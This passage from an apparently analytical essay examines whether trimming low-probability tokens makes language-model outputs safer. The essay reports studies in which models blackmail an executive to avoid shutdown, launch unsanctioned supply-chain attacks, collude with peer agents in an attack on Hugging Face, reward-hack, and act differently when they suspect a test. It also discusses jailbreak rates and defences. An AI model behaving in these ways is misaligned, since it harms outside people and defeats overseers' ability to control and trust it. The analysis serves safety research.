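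This is what we would expect from the trimming criterion, because the harm was not in the low-probability tail. In the main tests, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, about 65% of the smaller model's single replies to StrongREJECT requests were unsafe. If a model makes one choice with a 65% chance of harm, and a rule removes a tail with 5% of the probability, the chance of harm falls only to about 63%, even if every option in that tail was harmful. If the chance of harm had started at 5%, the same rule could have removed all of it.

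Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same two models after giving them a new form of safety training. The smaller model now complied with 5.4% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 66.0%, so most of its remaining harmful replies were relatively unlikely. Raising top-p or top-k to let in more tokens now made harmful replies more common, though less so than raising the temperature did. The temperature effect was strongest above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals.

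Together, the two studies suggest that trimming had almost no effect before safety training and a small effect after it. But the comparison is not controlled, because the researchers used different judges and measures of safety.

Greedy decoding, the strictest form of trimming, did not consistently make replies safer in Jiang and colleagues' study. They compared greedy replies from 12 reasoning models with replies sampled at the developers' usual settings, most of which already included some trimming. The sampled replies were safe more often for 7 of the 12 models on StrongREJECT and for 9 of the 12 on WildJailbreak. DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the DeepSeek models, gave safe replies to 84.7% of StrongREJECT requests when greedy and 93.7% when sampled. The sampled figures come from smaller sets of 60 and 50 requests, so small differences mean little. Still, the greedy replies should have been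 safer if unlikely tokens were the main source of harm.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that greedy decoding was at most slightly safer than sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a min-p of 0.1. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless questions and answers, then sent each version 440 unsafe requests. The Llama models complied slightly more often on average when sampled, but the ranges across five training runs overlapped considerably. The Mistral models showed no discernible difference.

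Min-p at its strictest setting is the same as greedy decoding, so using that setting would have made the Llama models slightly safer on average and left the Mistral models about the same. The experiment included no sampling without min-p, so it can't show whether min-p at 0.1 was already preventing some harm.

### One reply or the worst of many

Earlier work by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat showed a much larger effect of sampling settings. They reported that varying the settings produced harmful replies to 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a rival attack method. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) still cites their work as evidence that changing settings such as temperature can substantially raise the rate of harmful replies.

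*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two percentages aren't comparable. For each request, Huang and colleagues generated 8 replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. They used one model to pick the most harmful-looking reply and another to decide whether it was harmful. The rival method got one reply per request. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of harm per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one harmful reply.

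Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies per request at each setting, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are 100 requests.

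| Setting | Chance of harm per reply | One-sample rate | Worst-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% for 20 requests, 0 for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Loose | 92% for 20 requests, 2% for 80 | 20% | 70% |

The looser setting makes some requests less likely to get a harmful reply, but gives many others a small chance of one. The average chance stays the same, but most requests eventually get a harmful reply if they are repeated enough. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where raising the temperature lowered the chance of harm for many requests and raised it slightly from near zero for others.

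For the 13-billion-parameter model, stricter trimming did little to reduce the chance of a harmful reply to a request made once, but it did reduce the number of requests that would yield one if repeated. This benefit is limited because a persistent user can also reword the request, and Angell and colleagues found that wording can matter enormously. The results also vary between models. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the rate of harmful replies to requests made once rose more clearly with temperature.

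The same distinction applies to Jiang and colleagues' temperature result, because they score each request by the worst of several replies. In their main tests, 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's single replies to StrongREJECT requests were safe, but all five replies were safe for only 78.3% of requests. A fall in the stricter measure can therefore look larger than the change a user who asks once would notice.

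Trimming should help most when harm is rare, but rare harm is also the hardest to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the harm rate that a judge will report on average when each request gets one reply:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose α is 0.1%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 1%. The measured rate is then 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. If trimming cut the true rate in half, the measured rate would fall only to 1.04%, and a test on a few hundred requests would almost certainly miss the change. A null result for a very safe model is therefore weak evidence that trimming does nothing.

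The choice of test requests can also distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from one published set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A test that counts compliance with an acceptable request as harm will place "harm" among the model's likely replies, which trimming can't remove.

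### Where safety training puts the harm

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how harmful answers end up in the low-probability tail. They collected refusals from a safer source, including a model with its reasoning switched off, and trained a small classifier to predict which requests that source would refuse. They then trained each reasoning model to match the classifier's predictions, refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The seven-billion-parameter model's compliance fell by about 60 percentage points on StrongREJECT requests and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak requests.

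The tests used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 both before and after the safety training. Before the safety training, the model was therefore complying with about two-thirds of the harmful requests even with trimming on. Only the training changed between the tests, and no sampling setting in these studies had a comparable effect on the one-sample rate. The training also raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from 4.0% to 11.4%.

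Fraser and colleagues' results show the reverse process. Fine-tuning on harmless data made the Llama and Mistral models comply with substantially more harmful requests. In the most variable case, Llama models complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the data, depending on the random seed, even with min-p at 0.1. Harmful replies had become the usual ones, although the requests were no more dangerous than before.

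When Fraser and colleagues instead fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same harmless questions, it complied with far fewer harmful requests. The new content therefore seems to have done most of the damage, rather than the process of fine-tuning. (A closed model, GPT-4o-mini, became safer on average after fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to additional safeguards at OpenAI.)

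Low probability can therefore be a useful sign of harm in a chat model, but only because its developers made harmful replies improbable. They can do this by imitation, as Chen and colleagues did with examples of refusals, or by reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises harmful replies. Both methods need a source of judgements about which requests to refuse, and the sampling rule relies entirely on those judgements. An agent may never have had such training for the actions it now takes, and some harmful actions are common among agents. If a chat model's refusals weaken far enough, refusing can become the rare option, and trimming will then remove it.

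## When is the harmful action the likely one?

Safety training has made harmful replies rare in some chat models, but many other harmful actions remain common. A harmful action can be likely because the demonstrators often do it, because the situation makes it an obvious next step, or because training rewarded it. The model's probabilities can be accurate in all three cases.

### Harm that people demonstrate

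Programmers often write insecure code. Leaving out a security check saves effort, and the program usually runs just as well without it. A later break-in mostly hurts somebody else, so the programmer's share of the harm in the earlier cost formula is small. Insecure code should therefore be common in models' training data.

Coding agents also write a lot of insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks in seven languages. The instructions describe only what the code should do, and hidden tests check whether it works and whether it is secure. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. At least about two-thirds of each agent's working code was therefore insecure, since even the highest secure rate divided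 by the lowest working rate is only 34%.

These tasks come from places where a real vulnerability occurred, so the rate in ordinary programming is probably lower, but rates were also high on other benchmarks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of web applications. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), test attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs.

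High rates don't by themselves show that models copied the flaws from people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmark studies of this kind typically lack matched human-written code for comparison. The most direct evidence comes from an older study by Asare and colleagues, described in *Beyond Passing Tests*. They gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the corrected version, though less consistently than a human developer would.

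Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents the same task with either secure or insecure examples of similar code nearby. Every agent wrote less secure code next to the insecure examples. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average. The effect was much smaller for web applications, where insecure examples reduced security by an average of 3.4% compared with no examples. Telling agents to follow the existing style increased the copying, and warning them about the existing code reduced it but didn't stop it. Insecure examples made little difference when their flaws couldn't occur in the new program, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

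Trimming may even make such flaws more common, because a flaw is often a missing step. Suppose a model checks a user's input 8% of the time and skips the check 92% of the time. Top-p at 0.9 removes the option to check, so the chance of the flaw rises from 92% to 100%. If the model checked 30% of the time, top-p at 0.9 would keep both options, and the chance of the flaw would stay at 70%.

False statements can be likely for the same reason. Lin, Hilton and Evans made this point early, in *TruthfulQA* (2021), using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The models were GPT-3 and others of its time, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the effect of size is what we would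 expect if models that imitate human text better also reproduce popular mistakes more faithfully.

### Harm that the situation invites

An action can be rare overall and still be likely in a particular situation. For a chat model, rewording the request can be enough to make a rare response likely. An agent's situation also includes its task, the obstacles it has met, and everything it has read along the way.

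Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company and was given an ordinary business goal. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

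The researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way out, so these rates don't show how often models blackmail people in general. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary, which adds that the company knew of no such case in real use. Recognising the test also seemed to affect the rate. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The artificial set-up is less of a problem for the question of trimming, because it still shows that a few emails can make a very unusual act the most probable one, and a trimming rule would then keep it.

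*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from a different test, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Models were given difficult computer-security exercises in a simulation. The instructions named the permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model, without being asked, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means trying to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. They switched off the separate classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates describe the model without one of its safeguards.

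A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code, the most serious stage, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since some runs ended before the model could reach that stage.

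Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later ran the test on eight models, again with the classifiers off.

| Developer | Model | Runs reaching the most serious stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
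| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The newest Anthropic models have very low rates, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may partly come from recognizing tests better. Astra's rate may instead be too high, because its written reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have been more cautious if it had taken them for real. AISI still counts the attacks as failures because they broke the instructions either way.

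The two zeros may also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 did not carry out an attack, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, which suggests that it would attack more often where attacking was easier. An action can be rare simply because the model is unable to carry it out, just as the car's engine limited its acceleration.

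Small changes to the situation had large effects. In ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing, Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on one test of going beyond the authorised target. AISI, however, found the reverse order. A developer therefore can't measure the probability of a harmful act in one situation and assume it holds in others.

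The AISI tests followed an incident in July 2026. AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI exercise, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a public software project, who had no connection to the exercise.

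Järviniemi and colleagues recreated that case in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. But when they stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. A trimming rule uses only the probability that the model will act, which was high in the runs with 16 edits even though the model usually said the attack was harmful when asked.

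The situation that makes a harmful action likely can also include other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer-security tasks, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks, but they also showed a general inclination to help their peers.

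### Harm that training rewards

Reinforcement learning can make an action likely even if people almost never do it and nothing in the situation suggests it. The usual example is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, training can quickly make a rare harmful action likely. Suppose the reference model cheats on 0.1% of programming tasks and β is 0.1. If a task is impossible, honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1, so training multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy cheats about 96% of the time. With β at 0.2, it cheats 13% of the time. On an easy task where honest work also earns 1, cheating stays at 0.1%. If the model can tell impossible tasks from easy ones, the same training can therefore make cheating almost certain on impossible tasks while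 leaving it negligible on easy ones.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues documented such a change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to use them as training continued. The teacher agent in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues changed in the same way, learning to send empty replies without any such hints.

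The creators of the tasks in the Hugging Face incident estimate that 30% to 40% of them can't be solved in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Wijk and colleagues report that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They also cite a statement by OpenAI that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. This shows that the behaviour began before the July tests, but without data on how often it happened over time, we can't tell how much of it the reward caused.

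AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing the task contributed to Mythos 5's attacks, but they call their evidence relatively indirect. There is therefore a strong case that reward can make harm likely, but the evidence that it did so in these incidents is still incomplete.

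### Shares of runs and probabilities of actions

A share of runs is not the probability of an action, and trimming depends on the second. AISI's runs could last up to 200 turns. If Astra had the same small chance of attacking at every turn, a chance of 0.17% per turn would be enough to produce an attack in 29.2% of runs:

1 − (1 − 0.0017)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

For Sol, a 0.03% chance of an attack per turn would add up to about 6%. If the chance at each turn came from a single, clearly separate action, trimming could remove that action every time and prevent the attacks.

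But the same 29.2% could come from much more likely steps. AISI describes five stages, from investigating an outside target to attempting to deliver malicious code. If a run went on to each successive stage with a probability of 0.78, about 29% of runs would complete all five. Every step towards the attack would then be more likely than not, and the usual rules wouldn't remove any of them. Or about a third of runs might reach a point where attacking is 90% likely, while the rest never come near one. These cases all give about the same overall rate, so to tell them apart a developer would need the model's probabilities at each step, ideally added up over the different ways of carrying out that step.

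Shares of agents need similar care because they depend on which agents are counted. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of those that used the message board, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, they were only 3.5% of the total. Of the agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. These are different conditional probabilities, and the last is the most relevant to an agent that has already read its peers' messages.

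The 700 participants also can't be counted as 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model, because hundreds of the agents read the same messages and built on each other's work. One early message could have changed what all of them did next.

### Judging actions by a reference model

All of these rates describe deployed policies. A defender of trimming can reply that developers should instead use a reference model of human behaviour, which might assign low probability to the same actions. Few security professionals, for instance, would attack a stranger's software project to finish an exercise.

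Applying the cut-off to the reference model works well against harm that training rewarded. That model still gives the cheating a probability of only 0.1%, so a 1% cut-off would remove it, as with reformatting the partition in the earlier example. Detectors that compare a deployed policy with a trusted one also rely on the two differing in this way.

Low probability can flag a cheat only if the reference model has not picked up the behaviour itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model information about the cheats before reinforcement learning, so a copy saved just before that stage might have assigned the cheats a higher probability than an ordinary imitator would. A cheat can also consist of many steps that are each fairly likely under the reference model, as in the ten-step plan discussed earlier.

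The reply does little about harmful actions that people take themselves, since an accurate model of programmers predicts their insecure code. In the study by Asare and colleagues, a human developer would have repeated the flaws more consistently than Copilot did, so a perfect model of those developers would have given the flaws a higher probability. Applying the cut-off to a reference model could also block improvements. Suppose programmers include a certain security check 0.5% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% in the deployed policy. A 1% cut-off on the reference model would still remove the check.

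Developers could train the reference model only on code written by careful security experts. That would probably help, but they would first have to decide whose code was safe enough to copy. The protection would then come from that judgement of harm, which the low probabilities would only reflect.

When a situation invites harm, the probability of the harmful action depends on the context given to the reference model. If the deployed policy has the same context, the reference model may well predict the same action. An imitator given a project full of insecure code should predict more of it. One given emails about an affair and a planned shutdown might predict blackmail, because stories often continue that way, though this is a guess. AISI's tests compared deployed models with one another and included no human or imitator baseline, so they can't show whether an imitator would have given the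 attacks a low probability.

Low probability is a less reliable marker of danger in long runs, because much of the context consists of the deployed policy's own earlier actions. Once an agent has spent an hour preparing an attack, even a model of ordinary people may predict that it will continue. The silent teacher benefited from this, since continuing its silence added almost no divergence. A reference model that reads the full history is therefore most useful at the first departures from normal behaviour, which may look minor.

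A developer could instead show the reference model only the original task and the proposed action. Without the emails that make blackmail likely, the model would probably give it a tiny probability. But it would also give a tiny probability to many harmless actions prompted by the emails, such as a polite reply about a delayed invoice.

The choice of model also matters for harms that safety training has made rare. A harmful reply may still be likely under an imitator from before that training, so a developer who trims by that model's probabilities alone loses the benefit of the training. The invented figures below show the effect of a 1% cut-off under each model.

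| Action | Deployed probability | Reference probability | Which cut-off removes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat that training rewarded | 96% | 0.1% | Reference only |
| Harmful reply after refusal training | 0.1% | 60% | Deployed only |
| Common security flaw | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| Blackmail, reference model reads the emails | 80% | 30% | Neither |
| Blackmail, reference model reads only the task | 80% | 0.001% | Reference only |

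Applying both cut-offs would remove the cheat and the harmful reply but leave the security flaw. It would also remove any useful technique that people seldom use but the deployed policy learned through reinforcement learning.

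## What harmless or useful actions are rare?

The cost of removing improbable options depends on what they are. Some are errors that nobody would miss. Others are unusual but harmless, and a few are better or safer than anything the model considers likely. (An ordinary act can also look improbable because its probability is divided among many wordings.)

### Nonsense

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to get rid of nonsense. When they gave GPT-2 an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and sampled without trimming unlikely tokens, the model wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted someone saying "Lunch, marge". Its continuation of a story about stranded whales mentioned a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda".

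Measurements on passages of up to 200 tokens show that trimming too much causes a different failure. The second column gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, calculated from the reported perplexities. The last column gives HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when generated text is harder to tell from human text.

| Text | Typical token probability | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
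|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.081 | 0.3% | – |
| No trimming | 0.044 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Top-k at 40 | 0.145 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Greedy | 0.667 | 73.7% | – |

Text sampled from GPT-2 without trimming used tokens that were typically about half as probable as those in human text, so the sampling picked unlikely tokens too often. Greedy text was far too predictable and usually became repetitive. Top-p text came closest to human text.

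### The dispute over min-p

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more probable. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about rainbows whose obvious next word is "light". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p then allowed words such as "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

They claimed that min-p improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. One of their tests used Mistral 7B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

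| Temperature | No trimming | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Min-p has a large advantage at temperature 1.5, but it still scores well below plain sampling at 0.7. Somebody who only wants correct answers would do better to lower the temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out the third that were for sampling without trimming. They then compared min-p with top-p and with untrimmed sampling, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of these 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after they corrected for the number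 of tests. The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which is strict enough to hurt top-p's scores badly.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded the opposite from the second study, because min-p beat the other rules only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. A user looking for the best stories would therefore have no reason to prefer it.

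Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine open models on GSM8K, before and after chat training, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each trimming rule. Trying more settings tends to raise a rule's best score, so they compared the rules after equal numbers of tries. Min-p did about as well as the others in this comparison. They call for more research before concluding that all the rules are equivalent, and accept that the original data are weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures.

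A later experiment explains most of the disagreement. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. These models more often ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. On the fragile models that La Rosa ran with trimming, every trimming rule improved accuracy at 1.3, and the best rule brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7.

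On the six more robust models that La Rosa tested with trimming, no trimming rule clearly beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, the results can't exclude a gain of up to 9. Deployed systems usually default to temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so for many models the errors that trimming removes are mostly a problem at unusually high temperatures. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which already gained about 11 points from min-p at temperature 1.0.

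Newer sampling rules have the same limited opportunity to help. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the ranked list of tokens where the model's scores drop sharply, and reports that text quality holds up even at extreme temperatures. But La Rosa notes that in the paper's evaluation, the older rules scored within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1.0, and the samplers differed clearly only above temperature 2.

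The type of error also matters for safety. A reply that never reaches an answer is useless but rarely dangerous. A garbled command from an agent could do real damage, but these experiments tested written answers, not agent commands.

### Unusual but harmless words

If trimming makes little difference at ordinary temperatures, many of the tokens it removes are probably harmless. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*. They point out that nearly all trimming rules keep the top of the same ranked list of tokens and differ only in where they stop. Given the same random draws, two rules therefore produce identical text until a draw selects a token that only one of them allows.

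They did this with a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K problems, using min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95. Of the paired texts, 73% had diverged within 256 tokens and 93.5% within 1,024. In one pair, the texts diverged at the ninth token and both reached the correct answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban compared the accuracy of eight pairs of rules and found gaps of at most 2.4 percentage points, even though the two rules in a pair nearly always produced different texts. Tokens that one rule allows and the other forbids therefore appear often but have little effect on average accuracy. Some of these tokens may still have caused mistakes, offset by others that led to correct answers.

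People also often use improbable words. Holtzman and colleagues found that people rarely write many highly probable words in a row before using a less expected, more informative one. They suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

Suppose a model predicts people's word choices accurately and top-p removes exactly 5% of the probability at each step. A human text of 200 tokens would then have only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of containing none of the removed tokens. Almost any page a person writes would contain some, and very few of them would be dangerous.

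### Move 37

Some rare actions are valuable because people have overlooked them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge of the board. According to Envisioning's *move 37*, professional commentators at first thought this was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

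Fan Hui, the European champion, had been helping DeepMind test the program. Neuron Makers reports that he had never seen a person play such a move and thought it was beautiful. AlphaGo won the game and the match.

AlphaGo could choose move 37 because it did more than imitate people. Google DeepMind describes two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. Developers first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. During a match, it also searched through possible continuations. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a move's estimated value came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulations that played the game to its end. Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome the low probability that a human would play it.

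Searches of this kind commonly decide which move to examine next by giving each one a score:

score(a) = V(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

V(a) is the average result for move a so far, P(a) is the move's probability under the model of human play, N is the total number of examinations, and n(a) is how many of those were of move a. The constant c sets how much weight the human model gets.

Suppose two moves look equally good, with human probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, and the search has so far examined only the first. The first move's bonus shrinks each time the search examines it, and after about 5,000 examinations the rare move has the higher score. If the rare move then turns out well, V rises and the search keeps returning to it. A low human probability therefore only makes the search examine a move later, whereas min-p at 0.1 on the human probabilities would have removed the rare move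 before the search could examine it.

AlphaGo distinguished move 37 from bad moves by estimating its outcome, not by its rarity. After 36 moves, the board still had about 325 empty points, and people would almost never have chosen most of them, usually for good reason. Go is well suited to estimating outcomes because the rules settle who has won and a failed experiment means only a lost game. An agent that tries an unusual command on somebody's files has no such rules for judging the result, and a failure could damage the files.

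### Rare words that help reasoning

Improbable tokens can also be useful during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. It can therefore suppress a sensible but unusual word because the attempt containing it failed for another reason.

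*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern with words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Under standard training, these words survived mainly where the model was already confident about using them. Rewarding randomness in general made performance collapse even sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

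The researchers needed a way to protect the first group without encouraging the second. Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, they found that the exploratory words had consistently higher average probabilities than the irrelevant ones. They therefore made a trimmed copy of the model's distribution using min-p at 0.02, and penalised the model for drifting away from the copy. The penalty applied only when a token met all three of these conditions:

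- Its probability was among the lowest 1% in the training batch (0.5% for the larger model).
- It survived the min-p cut.
- It appeared in an attempt that scored below average.

Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, "wait" 0.03 and "cost" 0.001. Min-p at 0.02 puts the cut-off at 0.018, which keeps "wait" and removes "cost". Min-p at 0.1 puts it at 0.09, which removes both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

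The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Standard training | Best rival method | With protection for rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57.43% | 57.51% | 60.17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.56% | 51.49% | 52.54% |

The gain over the best rival was 2.66 points for the smaller model and about 1 point for the larger, older one. There was no gain on some benchmarks. The figures also compare each method's best score during training, which can overstate the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate. But filtering out the noise was essential, because training collapsed when Huang and colleagues removed the min-p cutoff and protected all the rarest tokens.

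The method protects any token that meets the three conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from "wait" or "however". On three of the five benchmarks, the researchers also tested the finished models with greedy decoding, which trims away every token except the most likely one. Rare tokens seem to have helped the models learn, but the experiment doesn't show that a trained model needs them when it answers.

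### Refusals in the tail

Safe actions can be rare too. For the disk-space agent, every trimming rule removed the option of asking the user a question. Trimming can also remove a chat model's refusal once an attack has made a harmful reply likely.

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the probabilities of the first tokens in models' responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In an example from Vicuna-7B, "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can begin a refusal, were still among the leading options.

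Their defence makes these refusals more likely. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first few tokens of each reply, they then consider only tokens that rank highly in both the original and the copy, and combine their probabilities:

P(x) ∝ p(x) + α · ( p′(x) − p(x) )

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the copy's, and α sets how far to move towards the copy. In the invented example below, α is 0.8 and the last three tokens always lead to a refusal.

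| First token | Original | Copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| I | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| As | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The original model refuses 9% of the time. Top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1 would leave only "Sure", so the model would never refuse. The combined distribution refuses 78% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that their defence did better than six others in tests on five models against six kinds of attack.

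A very loose trimming rule, such as min-p at 0.02, would do less damage than top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1. It would keep all four tokens, but the model would still comply about 90% of the time. The large improvement comes from the copy, which learned in training which requests to refuse.

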